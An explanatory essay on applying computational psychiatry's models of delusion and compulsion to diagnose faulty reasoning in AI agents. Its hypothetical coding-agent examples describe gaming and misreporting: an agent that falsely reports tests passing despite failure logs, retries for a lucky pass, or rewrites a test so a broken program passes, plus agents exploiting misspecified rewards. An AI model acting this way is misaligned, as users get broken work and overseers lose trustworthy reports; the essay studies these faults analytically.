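# Can computational psychiatry's models of disordered inference diagnose pathological AI reasoning?

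## What computational psychiatry is and why it was applied to machines

Computational psychiatry uses mathematical models to study mental disorders as faults in inference, learning or choice. The field starts from the claim that computation is the brain's distinctive function, as pumping is the heart's, so a disorder can be an error in computation. In *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness*, Huys, Browning and colleagues (2020) allow that a brain with no other neural problem can become ill because of what it has previously computed or learned.

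If a disorder can consist of a faulty computation, a machine that performs a similar computation might have a similar disorder. *Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) proposed examining artificial systems on that basis. Other researchers have since applied psychiatric models, or at least psychiatric terms, to AI systems that hold on to false beliefs, repeat useless actions or pursue a goal after it stops making sense. The models mostly use Bayesian inference to describe beliefs and reinforcement learning to describe the value of actions.

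### Beliefs and evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the rule by which evidence should change a belief. The belief before the evidence is the prior. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one, gives the posterior, the belief after the evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e:

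p(h | e) ∝ p(e | h) × p(h)

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is angry with her, and the colleague then walks past without a greeting. She thinks an angry colleague would do this 60% of the time and a merely distracted one 15% of the time. This gives 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for "angry" and 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 for "not angry", which are equal, so her belief that the colleague is angry should rise to 50%. That posterior becomes her prior for the next event, and a second silent encounter should raise it to 80%. The colleague then sends a friendly message, which Anna thinks is four times as likely from someone who is not angry (40% against 10%), so her belief should fall back to 50%.

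Now suppose the message hardly changes Anna's belief. At least two faults could be responsible. She may have started out close to certain. From a prior of 99.9%, the same message brings her down only to 99.6%. Or she may read the message differently. If she thinks an angry colleague would be just as likely to send it, to disarm her, then it isn't evidence either way and she stays at 80%. In both cases an onlooker sees a belief that contrary evidence fails to shift, though the fault is in the prior in the first case and in the likelihood in the second. Huys and colleagues describe this as a standing difficulty of the field, because what people do in an experiment normally reflects their posterior. One remedy is to present many different ambiguous stimuli and treat the bias common to all of them as the influence of the prior.

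When a belief is about a quantity, how far new evidence should move it depends on precision, which is the inverse of a distribution's variance and amounts to an estimate of reliability. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the new belief as the prior belief plus a weighted prediction error. The prediction error is the difference between what a person expected and what occurred, and its weight is the precision of the evidence divided by the sum of the precisions of the evidence and the prior belief.

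A person who expects a room to be at 20 degrees and sees a thermometer reading of 26 has a prediction error of 6. How much of that error they add to their estimate depends on how much they trust the thermometer relative to their expectation. If they treat the two as equally precise, the error gets a weight of one half and the new estimate is 23. If they treat the thermometer as four times as precise, the estimate is 24.8, and if they treat it as a quarter as precise, the estimate is 21.2.

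Much of the computational work on psychosis concerns this weighting. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) attributed delusions, hallucinations and several other signs to one fault, the wrong encoding of precision. In the version that Sterzer and colleagues call canonical, the brain gives prior beliefs too little precision or sensory data too much, so chance events seem significant and in need of explanation. This version has trouble explaining why delusions are hard to change, since weak priors should make beliefs easy to change. Some studies find stronger priors in psychosis, and Huys and colleagues saw no clear consensus on the pattern of impairment. Applying a Bayesian model of delusion to a machine therefore requires choosing among several.

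### Values and actions

Reinforcement learning is the mathematics of learning from reward and punishment. Its central quantity is value, the total reward that an agent can expect from a given situation onwards. After each step the agent corrects the value V of the situation s that it has just left:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new situation, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket is again a prediction error, which is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent expected. The equation attracted psychiatrists partly because the activity of dopamine neurons tracks this error surprisingly closely.

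An agent that relies on stored values of this kind is model-free. It keeps a running estimate of how well things have gone but doesn't represent why. For example, suppose a man has learned that opening a certain cupboard yields biscuits, and he gives that act a value of 10. If his learning rate is 0.1 and someone moves the biscuits, each fruitless visit removes a tenth of the remaining value. The value drops to 9, then 8.1, and takes seven visits to fall below 5. A model-based agent stores a map of what leads to what and works out the value of an action when it has to choose. If it is told that the biscuits have moved, it stops going to the cupboard at once. This takes more computation because the number of possible futures to simulate can grow exponentially.

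Researchers link model-based choice to goal-directed control, which means acting for an expected outcome, and model-free choice to habit, in which a cue triggers an action regardless of the outcome's current value. Huys and colleagues report a shift from goal-directed control towards habit in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The same shift appears in binge eating, methamphetamine dependence and schizophrenia, but not in alcohol use disorder. It is most closely associated with a general "compulsive" factor derived from several questionnaires. The measure therefore detects a tendency shared by several diagnoses and would be a poor test for OCD in particular.

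### Delusion and compulsion in the clinic

The American psychiatric manual, the DSM, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", a definition that does not mention falsehood. In *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) explain that resistance to evidence matters more because everybody forms mistaken beliefs, including odd ones, and these are of less clinical interest if people give them up when the facts contradict them. Yet of the 74 published models they found that address why delusions last, only two were specifically about that question, and the rest dealt mainly with how delusions begin.

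The World Health Organization's ICD-11 has a more demanding definition, which CISMeF's *Delusion* entry reproduces. The belief must be demonstrably untrue or not shared by others, and it cannot be one that the person's culture ordinarily accepts. An experimenter can measure resistance to evidence in a machine, but the cultural exclusion has no obvious machine equivalent.

Compulsion is harder to transfer to machines. The US National Institute of Mental Health's guide *Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* gives handwashing, counting and checking that the oven is off as examples. People with OCD generally cannot control such acts even when they know they are excessive. They get no pleasure from them beyond a brief relief from anxiety, and spend more than an hour a day on their obsessions or compulsions. The ICD-11 wording in CISMeF's *Compulsions* entry describes behaviours that a person "feels driven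 to perform".

These descriptions share no agreed definition of compulsive behaviour. *Defining Compulsive Behavior* (Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2019) found nine definitions in the psychiatric literature and separated them into what the person feels, what an observer can see and what supposedly drives the behaviour. An observer can see that an act is repetitive, does not suit the situation, impairs the person's functioning and follows a stereotyped form. But the paper recommends a definition based on experience, in which the person feels that he or she "has to" perform the act while aware that it does not serve his or her overall goal. *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* endorses this definition and argues that compulsive behaviour need not have harmful consequences, since many people with OCD or Tourette syndrome can hold back for a while when harm threatens.

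On such a definition, a log of an AI system's actions could not establish a compulsion, because it does not record feelings. When applied to machines, the word can therefore mean only repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences or its lack of any useful result. This meaning keeps the behavior an observer can see but omits the feelings that many clinicians regard as essential.

### What a model adds to a list of symptoms

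Clinical definitions group cases by how they look, but cases that look alike can have different causes. Teufel and Fletcher (2016), in *The promises and pitfalls of applying computational models*, compare two runners who use too much oxygen at a given speed. One has poor posture or stride and the other has an inefficient heart and circulation, so they need different training despite having the same measurement.

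Their psychiatric example is that people with schizophrenia tend to gather less evidence than others before deciding under uncertainty. The accepted explanation was that gathering more evidence felt burdensome to them. When researchers made that burden an explicit variable in a mathematical model, it failed to explain the behaviour, and random noise in the decision process explained it better. If the theory had remained purely verbal, the mistake could have gone unnoticed indefinitely. The models Huys and colleagues favour must also generate behaviour, so that researchers can run them on the task the patients performed and compare the models' choices with the patients' choices.

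The distinction also matters for treatment. In *Developing algorithmic psychiatry via multi-level spanning computational models*, Halassa, Frank and colleagues (2025) point out that a careful psychiatrist checks whether a patient's low mood is part of a bipolar disorder before prescribing antidepressants, because bipolar disorder would call for a mood stabiliser. They argue that psychiatry already reasons about hidden causes and that formal models would let it do so more exactly.

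Teufel and Fletcher warn that a sound measure can mislead when people apply it in a setting where its assumptions fail. For example, a runner's oxygen use at a steady pace predicts results over long distances but is a poor guide to sprinting, where other limits apply. The warning is relevant to AI because a model of human belief fitted to a language model could fail in the same way while still producing a numerical result.

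### Which parts of psychiatry can carry over

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register. The problem is addition, so the order of the items does not affect the total. The procedure is some method of adding, and the machinery may be cogs or circuits.

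Much of psychiatry concerns the level of machinery. Dopamine, serotonin and the drugs that act on them have no counterpart in a computer chip, and Schulz and Dayan accept that people and machines differ most at this level. Bayesian updating and value learning don't depend on neurons. They belong to the levels of the problem and the procedure, which can carry over to machines. Machines do have physical or near-physical workings, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists the methods researchers use to study their artificial neurons and circuits. These methods belong to computer science, with inspiration from neuroscience, and a psychiatrist's knowledge of receptors contributes nothing to them.

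Ku and colleagues also describe a machine fault that the computational level explains without psychiatry. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. This is probably because 30 appears more often in written text, which the model was trained to predict. No human disorder resembles this fault. Marr's levels are therefore useful for machines whether or not the psychiatric models are, and their success is not evidence that those models can diagnose AI reasoning.

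### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word of a text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, which persist from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model reads before it answers, including its own earlier output. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a reply depends on the weights, the context and a random draw among the words those two allow. (This is Marc-André Schulz; Eric Schulz wrote the 2020 proposal.) Because of the random draw, two identical copies with the same input can behave differently, so any fair comparison needs repeated runs.

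The model becomes an agent when software lets it act. The model writes a command, for example to run a program or search the web. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing its next command. Each input now depends on the results of the model's earlier actions. Some systems also write notes in memory files, which they read at the start of every later session.

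A model's false belief can be stored in its context, a memory file or its weights. Researchers can narrow down which by starting a new conversation that carries over no earlier context or memory files, a test psychiatrists cannot run on a patient. If the belief comes back, it is in the weights; otherwise, it was in the context or the memory files.

The loop also complicates the use of reinforcement learning as a diagnostic model. For many agents that learn purely by trial and error and never see text, the value equation describes fairly literally what they compute. In a language-model agent, reward changes the weights during training, but the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. When such an agent repeats a failing command twenty times in one session, it is not lowering a stored value by a tenth at a time, as the man at the cupboard did. It may still behave as if it were, but testing that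 requires an experiment.

### From patients to computers

The idea that machines might have mental disorders predates the 2020 proposal. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) brought it to AI safety, and its references include a 2017 article by H. Ashrafian on whether artificial intelligences can suffer from mental illness. Schulz and Dayan gave a general reason to expect an overlap.

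They argue that any agent in a complicated world must choose among actions while knowing only some of the relevant facts, and that the world changes as the agent acts. In Bayesian decision theory, the agent makes the best choice by inferring the state of the world, predicting the long-run reward of each action and taking the action with the highest. Outside very simple cases, no one can do that calculation in full, however fast the hardware. Every real agent therefore relies on shortcuts, and every shortcut fails somewhere. Because the difficulty comes from the task rather than from biology, artificial agents face the same trade-offs as people and can fail in the same ways, by solving the wrong problem, being adapted to the wrong environment or reaching the wrong solution.

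The argument gives good grounds for expecting machines to fail, and some grounds for expecting their failures to fall into the same broad categories as human ones. It does not show that a machine will fail in the particular ways that people with OCD or schizophrenia do, because that depends on which shortcuts the machine uses. Schulz and Dayan themselves note that machines are not subject to fatigue, boredom or the tight limits of human memory.

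They also imagined a diagnostic manual for computers, the "DSM5c", named after the DSM-5. Its entries would have included fragility when a component fails and poor adjustment after rare, extreme events. Automated trading programs, for instance, can shut down in a sudden market swing and make it worse. Another entry covered social behaviour, because machines with little grasp of other minds might act in ways that would count as a personality disorder in a human being. The list describes the machines of 2020, before chatbots trained on vast amounts of human conversation came into general use. Their reason for wanting something like psychiatry is less dated. They argue that when a machine's behaviour arises from millions of weights, trying to correct it by rewriting them by hand is "a fool's errand". Experimenters have since learned to edit weights and to intervene on a model's internal activity,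 so the analogy with a closed skull is weaker than it was.

Schulz and Dayan attached two caveats. The first was that computational psychiatry was in its earliest days and its usefulness was uncertain. This is still largely true. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, a review from January 2026, lists unsolved obstacles to clinical use, including that two people with the same diagnosis may share no symptoms. The second caveat was that they would consider bad decisions and leave aside emotions, a question on which they "pragmatically, if pusillanimously, punt". Later work has mostly done the same. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) looks for symptoms that sustain one another inside a language model and explicitly does not assume that the model experiences anything.

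The evidence so far is limited. Schulz and Scheuber use *account* only for a theory of a human process that is supported by studies of people and precise enough to predict results. They examined 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce a comparable state in them. Three tested an account against rival theories, and none of those tests was conclusive.

It is still unclear whether these models detect and classify AI failures better than a plain description of the fault does. Suppose a coding agent keeps reporting that its program passes every test, although the test log shows a failure. An engineer may find that the log was too long and the software cut off the end before passing it to the agent. That explanation is complete and shows what to fix, so calling the agent deluded adds nothing. But if the agent had the whole log in its context and still did not change its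 claim, it matters whether it gave the log too little weight, started from too strong a prior, or treated its own earlier statement as evidence. A psychiatric model would be useful if it could distinguish these causes.

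## Deciding whether an agent's behaviour is a malfunction

A diagnosis starts by naming a standard that the behaviour fails to meet. Suppose a coding agent runs the same failing test of a program forty times in a row. This may not be a fault, even though it looks like one, if the user told the agent to keep trying or if the test needs a server that is slow to start.

Jerome Wakefield proposed in the early 1990s that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction, a standard that has been influential in psychiatry. The condition must harm the person by the standards of their culture, and it must result from an internal mechanism failing to perform its natural function. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* explains that Wakefield defines natural function by evolutionary history. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped past organisms survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function.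 The sound of the heartbeat is only a by-product because it did not contribute to survival or reproduction.

Harm alone does not show that an agent has malfunctioned. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* points out that people can fail at work or in a marriage even when no mental mechanism has failed, and that drinking often harms people who have no disorder. Similarly, an agent that wastes its user's money by following a badly written instruction exactly has done harm without malfunctioning.

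Wakefield's harm requirement is hard to apply to machines because it refers to harm to the individual who has the condition. Schulz and Scheuber leave open whether a machine can be harmed, so they treat a state induced in one as at most a model of the process behind a disorder. An engineer can count harm to users instead. The judgement is then more like finding a defect in a product than diagnosing a patient, and "malfunction" is a better term for the fault than "disorder".

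### What an agent is supposed to do

Because a trained model has no evolutionary history to determine its function, the obvious substitutes are what its designers intended, what its training rewarded and how it performed in the past.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the designers' intention as the standard, so a system can malfunction either by failing to do what they meant it to do or by doing it through a mechanism they did not intend. A possibly apocryphal story retold by Schulz and Dayan illustrates the second kind. A neural network learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, but the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. It gave the right answers on those photographs but would have missed a tank photographed in sunshine. The standard is weak because intentions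 are often vague or divided. The developer, the company that deploys an agent and the user may want different things, and perhaps none of them considered how often the agent should rerun a test.

The training objective is the closest parallel to Wakefield's natural function, because it explains why the model's mechanisms exist. Training strengthens whatever scores well, much as selection preserves whatever aids reproduction. But this standard counts too many errors as proper functioning. When GPT-4 miscounted letters because 30 is a more common number than 29, it was arguably doing what training to predict text had shaped it to do. If developers misspecify a reward, an agent that exploits the mistake is also performing its function in this sense.

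A model's earlier performance is much easier to measure, but comparing the model against it shows only that something has changed. The comparison would also show a change if the model had learned to check its work more carefully. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that none of their criteria determines whether a changed state is a deficit.

The designers' intention, or the task the user set, is the best standard for calling a behaviour a malfunction. Earlier performance can show when the malfunction began, and the training objective may explain why.

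### Three kinds of fault

It is possible to know that an agent has malfunctioned without knowing why. *M-CARE* (2026), a system for writing up AI behavioural conditions as clinical cases, groups its 20 cases by cause for the same reason that doctors stopped classifying fevers by their pattern over time. Malaria, typhoid and endocarditis can all produce an intermittent fever but need different treatments.

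*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2015) classifies bad decisions more generally by cause, and Schulz and Dayan applied this classification to machines. Bad decisions can come from how an agent frames its task, its experience in its environment, or the mechanisms it uses to find an answer. Schulz and Dayan call these the wrong problem, the wrong environment and the wrong solution. Any of these causes could make an agent run a failing test forty times.

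An agent solving the wrong problem pursues a goal other than the intended one, and may do so very competently. Schulz and Dayan suggest that some human anxiety works like this, when a person tries to avoid every possible catastrophe and becomes more cautious than others think reasonable. The coding agent's user wants a working program, but the agent may be trying to get a pass recorded. If the broken program passes by luck 5% of the time, forty attempts give an 87% chance of at least one pass, so retrying is a good strategy for that goal.

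An agent adapted to the wrong environment has the right goal and a policy that used to work. Schulz and Dayan describe an experiment in which a cup of food retreated at twice a chick's speed when the chick approached, and came closer when the chick moved away. Chicks approach food by default, which is sensible almost everywhere else. The coding agent may have trained on tests that kept failing until a slow server had started, often after fifty attempts. That could explain why it keeps rerunning a test that fails because of a bug.

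The agent is doing what its training rewarded but not what its user wants, so whether its behaviour counts as a malfunction depends on the standard used. In *The computational psychiatry of reward*, Moutoussis, Story and Dolan (2015) argue that there is no firm line between maladapted and diseased decision-making, because past experience becomes part of the brain's structure. Their example is an accent acquired in childhood, which makes it very hard for an adult to speak a new language like a native. In a broad sense, childhood learning has "damaged" the brain for that purpose.

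An agent reaches the wrong solution when it has the right goal and the relevant information but calculates poorly. The coding agent may have enough evidence to work out that another attempt is useless, but rely on a shortcut such as repeating its previous step.

A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The experimenter removes chance, so that the unchanged program always fails, and gives the agent proof of this. The agent must also be able to edit the test file more easily than it can repair the program. An agent adapted to the wrong environment should now stop retrying and repair the program, while an agent whose only goal is a recorded pass should stop retrying and rewrite the test so that the broken program passes. If the agent accepts the proof but keeps retrying, the way it chooses actions is at fault.

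Schulz and Dayan suggest changing the utility function of an agent that has the wrong goal, and giving new experience to one whose expectations come from the wrong environment. An agent that chooses its own actions may otherwise never discover its mistake. For example, a child who has learned that promised rewards don't arrive, and so always takes the immediate one, may never find out that the adults around them have become reliable. If the fault is in a shortcut, they suggest resetting its parameters, such as the one that sets the balance between planning and using stored values. This is practical in many reinforcement-learning programs, but a language model has no single number that controls that balance.

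The categories can overlap. *M-CARE* allows a case to have both a remote cause in training and an immediate mechanism, and the coding agent's shortcut could have come from its training environment.

### Why no behaviour is irrational in itself

The experiment assumes that the agent accepts the proof. An agent that expects strongly enough that the test will eventually pass could read the proof, discount it and keep retrying, which would make it look just like an agent that cannot calculate.

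An agent can seem to discount evidence when it is reasoning correctly. Suppose an agent has written a program and puts the odds that it works at 99 to 1. It then receives an error log that is five times as likely if the program is broken. The odds fall to 99 to 5, or about a 95% probability that the program works. An observer sees the agent read an error log and still report success, although it has followed Bayes' theorem exactly. A second independent log of the same strength would lower the probability to about 80%, and a third to about 44%.

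Utilities can produce the same report. Suppose the agent gains G from correctly reporting success, loses L from a false report and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is its probability that the program works, it should report success whenever

p / (1 − p) > L / G

An agent that is 95% sure the program works should report success unless a false report is about twenty times as bad as a correct one is good. An agent that is only 20% sure should also report success if a false report is less than a quarter as bad as a correct one is good. The same report can therefore come from an agent that is confident or from one that cares little about false reports.

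*What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* gives the general result, the complete class theorem: any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and possibly more than one. A rule is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one, so the theorem leaves out some plainly wasteful rules. Moutoussis, Story and Dolan go further and state that any pattern of behaviour is optimal under some cost structure. One could always suppose, for example, that the coding agent values rerunning tests for its own sake.

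This casts doubt on the idea of a fault in inference. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, accept this and propose that patients may reason optimally from a poor model of the world. They think researchers should look for the unusual prior beliefs that make a patient's behaviour optimal instead of assuming that the inference is broken. Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, agree that any behaviour fits some set of priors and utilities, but think that drug-induced psychosis and dementia probably do involve broken inference.

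The problem is less serious than it looks, because researchers can test priors and utilities separately. The theorem shows that a suitable pair exists for a fixed pattern of behaviour, but not that the same pair will predict what the agent does when the evidence or the payoffs change.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues used such changes in a game where each player could take a small offer of between 9 and 35 pence or wait for 80 pence, at the risk of ending up with nothing. They varied the size of the small offer and the length of the game. A player who takes the small offer early may doubt that the large one will come, or may care little about the difference. By fitting a model to each player's choices, the researchers estimated the player's expectations about the offers separately from the player's sensitivity to money. They also estimated how confident players were that their chosen plan would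 succeed, and found that more confident players waited longer. Their extension of this work to addiction is based on simulations.

The same approach would work on the agent that discounts its error log. An experimenter could keep the payoffs fixed and add independent error logs one at a time. If correct and false reports carry equal stakes, an agent with prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of success should stop reporting success at the third log, while an agent that gives logs no weight will never stop. Then the experimenter could keep the logs fixed and increase the penalty for a false report, which should make the careless agent stop reporting success well before the confident one does.

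These estimates still depend on the model that the researchers fit, so they should check that a prior inferred from one task also predicts behaviour on another. If every new task requires a new prior to make the agent's behaviour look rational, the priors explain nothing and "broken inference" is the simpler description.

Measuring an agent's utility accurately doesn't settle what the agent ought to value. Moutoussis, Story and Dolan concede that psychiatry has no rigorous account of which utilities count as mentally healthy, and that the line between eccentric reasoning and disorder is often a cultural judgement. The question is easier for a coding agent because someone has given it a task. If it was asked for a working program and delivers a recorded test pass instead, it has malfunctioned, even if that result scores highly on the utility it was maximising.

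### Comparing an agent with its own copy

Psychiatrists usually compare a patient with the general population or with what is known of the patient's past. Neither comparison shows what caused a change. A better comparison is possible with machines, and Schulz and Scheuber base their cause criterion on it. The criterion is a standard for showing that something in a machine changed and that a particular history caused the change. The experimenter compares the machine with an identical copy that did not go through that history, running both many times under the same conditions. If a consistent difference remains, the history caused it.

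Suppose the coding agent, with forty failures in its context, reruns the test in 45 of 50 trials, while the copy, given the same test without that record, starts rerunning it repeatedly in only 4 of 50. The session has then changed the agent's behaviour, but the comparison does not show whether the error messages, the agent's own repeated commands or the length of the record caused the change. Testing further copies, each with one of these removed, could show which. If the copy reruns the test just as often as the agent, the session did not change this behaviour, and the right comparison is with the model before some earlier stage of training.

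Starting a new conversation with nothing carried over then shows whether the changed state lasts. Schulz and Scheuber take the idea from drug-induced psychosis. In 1958, Connell described 42 people who had become psychotic after taking amphetamine and whose symptoms looked exactly like those of paranoid schizophrenia. Later experimenters produced the same psychosis in volunteers, and it cleared within days of stopping the drug. Diagnostic manuals therefore distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether it persists after intoxication and withdrawal.

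If a language model's state disappears in a new conversation, it was in the context, not the weights. One example is GPT-4's higher scores on an anxiety questionnaire after it had read about a traumatic event. A state that persists in new conversations is in the weights, as in models that researchers have trained on flawed code. Clearing the context may cure the first kind of state but will not affect the second. If an agent keeps memory files, the experimenter can add them to an otherwise empty conversation to see whether the behaviour returns.

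*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a looser test. If a pattern of behaviour persists across different prompts, roles and objectives, the paper attributes it to the model's underlying architecture and representations. If the pattern changes with them, the paper attributes it to the agent's setting. This is a reasonable first check, but it can mislead, because training can leave a tendency in the weights that only certain prompts bring out, and that tendency would seem to come from the setting.

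The remaining question is whether the agent has lost an ability or changed its disposition, meaning what it does when its abilities are intact. Moutoussis, Story and Dolan describe the same problem in people as telling "I can't" from "I don't care". Suppose one button delivers a piece of jellied eel four times in ten and another six times in ten, and someone presses both equally often. They may be unable to work out the frequencies, or they may not want the eel.

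Schulz and Scheuber give examples of AI systems that lost an ability and of others that only changed their choices. Some trial-and-error agents that had relied too heavily on their earliest experience became worse at learning the rest of their task. In other experiments, a language model kept its skills but made different choices after researchers altered its internal activity. A questionnaire score cannot distinguish a lost ability from a change in choices, which is one reason only 11 of the 43 studies Schulz and Scheuber examined fully met the cause criterion.

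The experimenter can leave the forty failures in the coding agent's context and ask it directly what is wrong with the program. If the agent finds the bug, it still had the ability to do so but was not using it. If it repeatedly fails while its copy succeeds, the long session has probably impaired that ability. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a differently worded request might still get the right answer.

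## Measuring whether an agent's beliefs follow the evidence

If an agent can find a bug when asked but otherwise keeps reporting that its program works, it may be giving the evidence too little weight. Many theories of delusion describe this kind of mistake. Of 74 models of why delusions persist, Lincoln and colleagues classed 17 as Bayesian.

Grether's α–β model, a formula from economics, sets out the possible mistakes. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use it to describe people who update badly. It raises the two parts of Bayes' theorem to powers. For two rival hypotheses:

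posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

If the exponents on the prior (α) and the evidence (β) are both 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem. An agent gives the prior too little weight if α is below 1 and too much if α is above 1, and the same is true of β and the evidence. A β of 2 could also mean that the agent counted each piece of evidence twice, as in circular inference.

Suppose a coding agent puts the odds that its program works at 9 to 1, or 90%, then reads a log that is three times as likely if the program is broken. By Bayes' theorem, the odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. If α, the weight on the agent's prior, is 0.5, its estimate drops to 50%. If α is 1.5, the estimate stays at 90%. But the estimate also drops to 50% if α is normal, at 1, and β, the weight on the evidence, is 2. So this one observation can't show whether the agent underweights its prior or overweights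 the log.

Starting the agent from even odds distinguishes a weak prior from over-reading logs, because the prior odds are then 1, and 1 raised to the power α is still 1. After reading the same log, the agent with the weak prior gives its program a 25% chance of working, while the agent that over-reads logs gives it 10%.

### The beads task

The usual test of reasoning in people with delusions also starts from even odds. *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* describes a task in which an experimenter presents two jars, one with 85 black beads and 15 red and the other with the reverse. The experimenter chooses a jar and shows beads from it one at a time, and the participant has to say when they are certain which jar it is.

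One black bead makes the mainly black jar 85% likely. A second raises that to 97% and a third to 99.5%, while a red bead after two black ones brings it back to 85%. In a harder version with 60:40 jars, two black beads give only 69%, and black beads must outnumber red by nine before the probability passes 97%.

Researchers count the beads a person asks for and usually define "jumping to conclusions" as deciding after two or fewer. On the easier jars, someone who stops after two black beads has a 97% chance of being right. A person who jumps to conclusions may therefore judge the probabilities correctly but stop early because they accept less certainty or find the task dull.

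In *A Proposed Probabilistic Method for Distinguishing Between Delusions and Other Environmental Judgements*, Huq and colleagues brought the task into delusion research by testing 15 patients with active delusions, 15 patients with other disorders and 15 controls. Many later studies found that people with delusions ask for fewer beads. In *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan combined 35 studies and linked this bias to current delusions rather than schizophrenia in general.

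If haste helped cause delusions, people with stronger delusional tendencies should be hastier, but the evidence that they are is thin. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* (So and Kwok, 2015) compared 28 patients with 35 delusion-prone and 32 other members of the public. The patients decided soonest on both sets of jars, but the delusion-prone group was no hastier than the other members of the public, and was less hasty on the easier jars. *Jumping to Conclusions About the Beads Task?* (2015) pooled 23 samples from the general population and found a correlation of −0.10 between delusional ideas and the number of beads requested. In eight samples of people with current delusions, the correlation was −0.13, with an interval that included zero.

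A large trial found no clear difference even between patients and controls. In *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, 53% of 300 patients jumped to conclusions on a version of the beads task that used fish, against 41% of 51 healthy people. With so few controls, the 12-point gap is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the trial does not rule out a real difference. Among the patients, jumping to conclusions did not correlate with delusional conviction, which is more damaging to the theory.

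Asking for a probability after each bead directly tests how people update their beliefs. *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia* tested 30 patients and 32 controls this way, and the patients' answers deviated further from Bayes' theorem than the controls' did, mainly with the 60:40 jars. This fits the noisy decision-making that Teufel and Fletcher describe.

An agent can take the same test with log files in place of beads. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in the database code or the network code, and each log points to the right one 85% of the time. An agent that reads one log pointing to the database code, puts the probability at 85% and starts rewriting that code has judged the evidence correctly but acted on modest certainty. If it puts the probability at 99%, it has given the log too much weight, with a β of about 2.6. The experimenter needs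 both the stated probability and the time of the decision to distinguish these two cases. The test also needs new materials, since the jars are probably in a language model's training text.

### Weak priors and strong priors

Most everyday evidence is more ambiguous than the colour of a bead, and predictive-processing accounts attribute psychosis to faults in how the brain interprets it. In these accounts, the brain is a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. Whatever the prediction fails to explain passes upwards as a prediction error, weighted by its precision.

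Fletcher and Frith proposed that a single shift in this balance could produce both hallucinations and delusions. Teufel and Fletcher explain that earlier theories treated perception and belief as separate processes and attributed these symptoms to one or the other. In a hierarchy, the same disturbance can appear as a strange perception at a low level or a strange belief at a high one.

Suppose a woman expects the colours of passing cars to vary by chance. If that expectation has too little precision, three red cars in a row produce a large prediction error that her ordinary beliefs cannot explain. She then adopts the belief that someone is signalling to her, because it would have predicted the cars. This is the standard weak-prior account, which Adams, Stephan and colleagues extended to other signs of psychosis.

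Ryan McKay's account of delusion is similar but does not need a hierarchy. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* summarises it as saying that people with delusions favour whichever hypothesis best explains the data and neglect how improbable it was to begin with. McKay was objecting to a theory in which patients cannot absorb evidence against their delusion. He asked why such patients would have absorbed the strange evidence that started it.

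Some perceptual findings support the idea that priors are weak in psychosis. A visual illusion usually works because an expectation overrides what reaches the eye, and *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* cites work in which people with psychosis were less susceptible to some illusions. The paper's own study found the opposite in a task that required reasoning about clearly visible evidence, where psychosis-prone people held on to their early beliefs.

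Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) produced the best-known evidence for strong priors. In their task, as described in *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, participants saw a checkerboard paired with a faint tone over 12 blocks of 30 trials, and the tone was absent increasingly often in later blocks. They pressed a button to report whether they had heard it and held it down longer if they were confident. Everyone confidently reported some tones that had not occurred, but people with a history of clinically significant hallucinations did so far more often. A hierarchical Bayesian model fitted to the responses explained this as over-reliance on prior beliefs.

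Bayes' theorem shows how expecting a sound could lead someone to hear one that isn't there. Suppose the input to the ear is three times as likely without a tone as with one. A listener who had put the chance of a tone at 80% should still think there was a 57% chance of one, while a listener who had put it at 50% should think there was a 25% chance.

These results concern hallucinations, and a prior about a tone is very different from a belief in a conspiracy. Researchers also disagree about what a strong prior is. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* modelled it as slow learning from new evidence, but that model did not meet the study's criteria for explaining hallucinations. A bias that people bring into the laboratory would explain some of the data better, but normal learning should gradually remove it.

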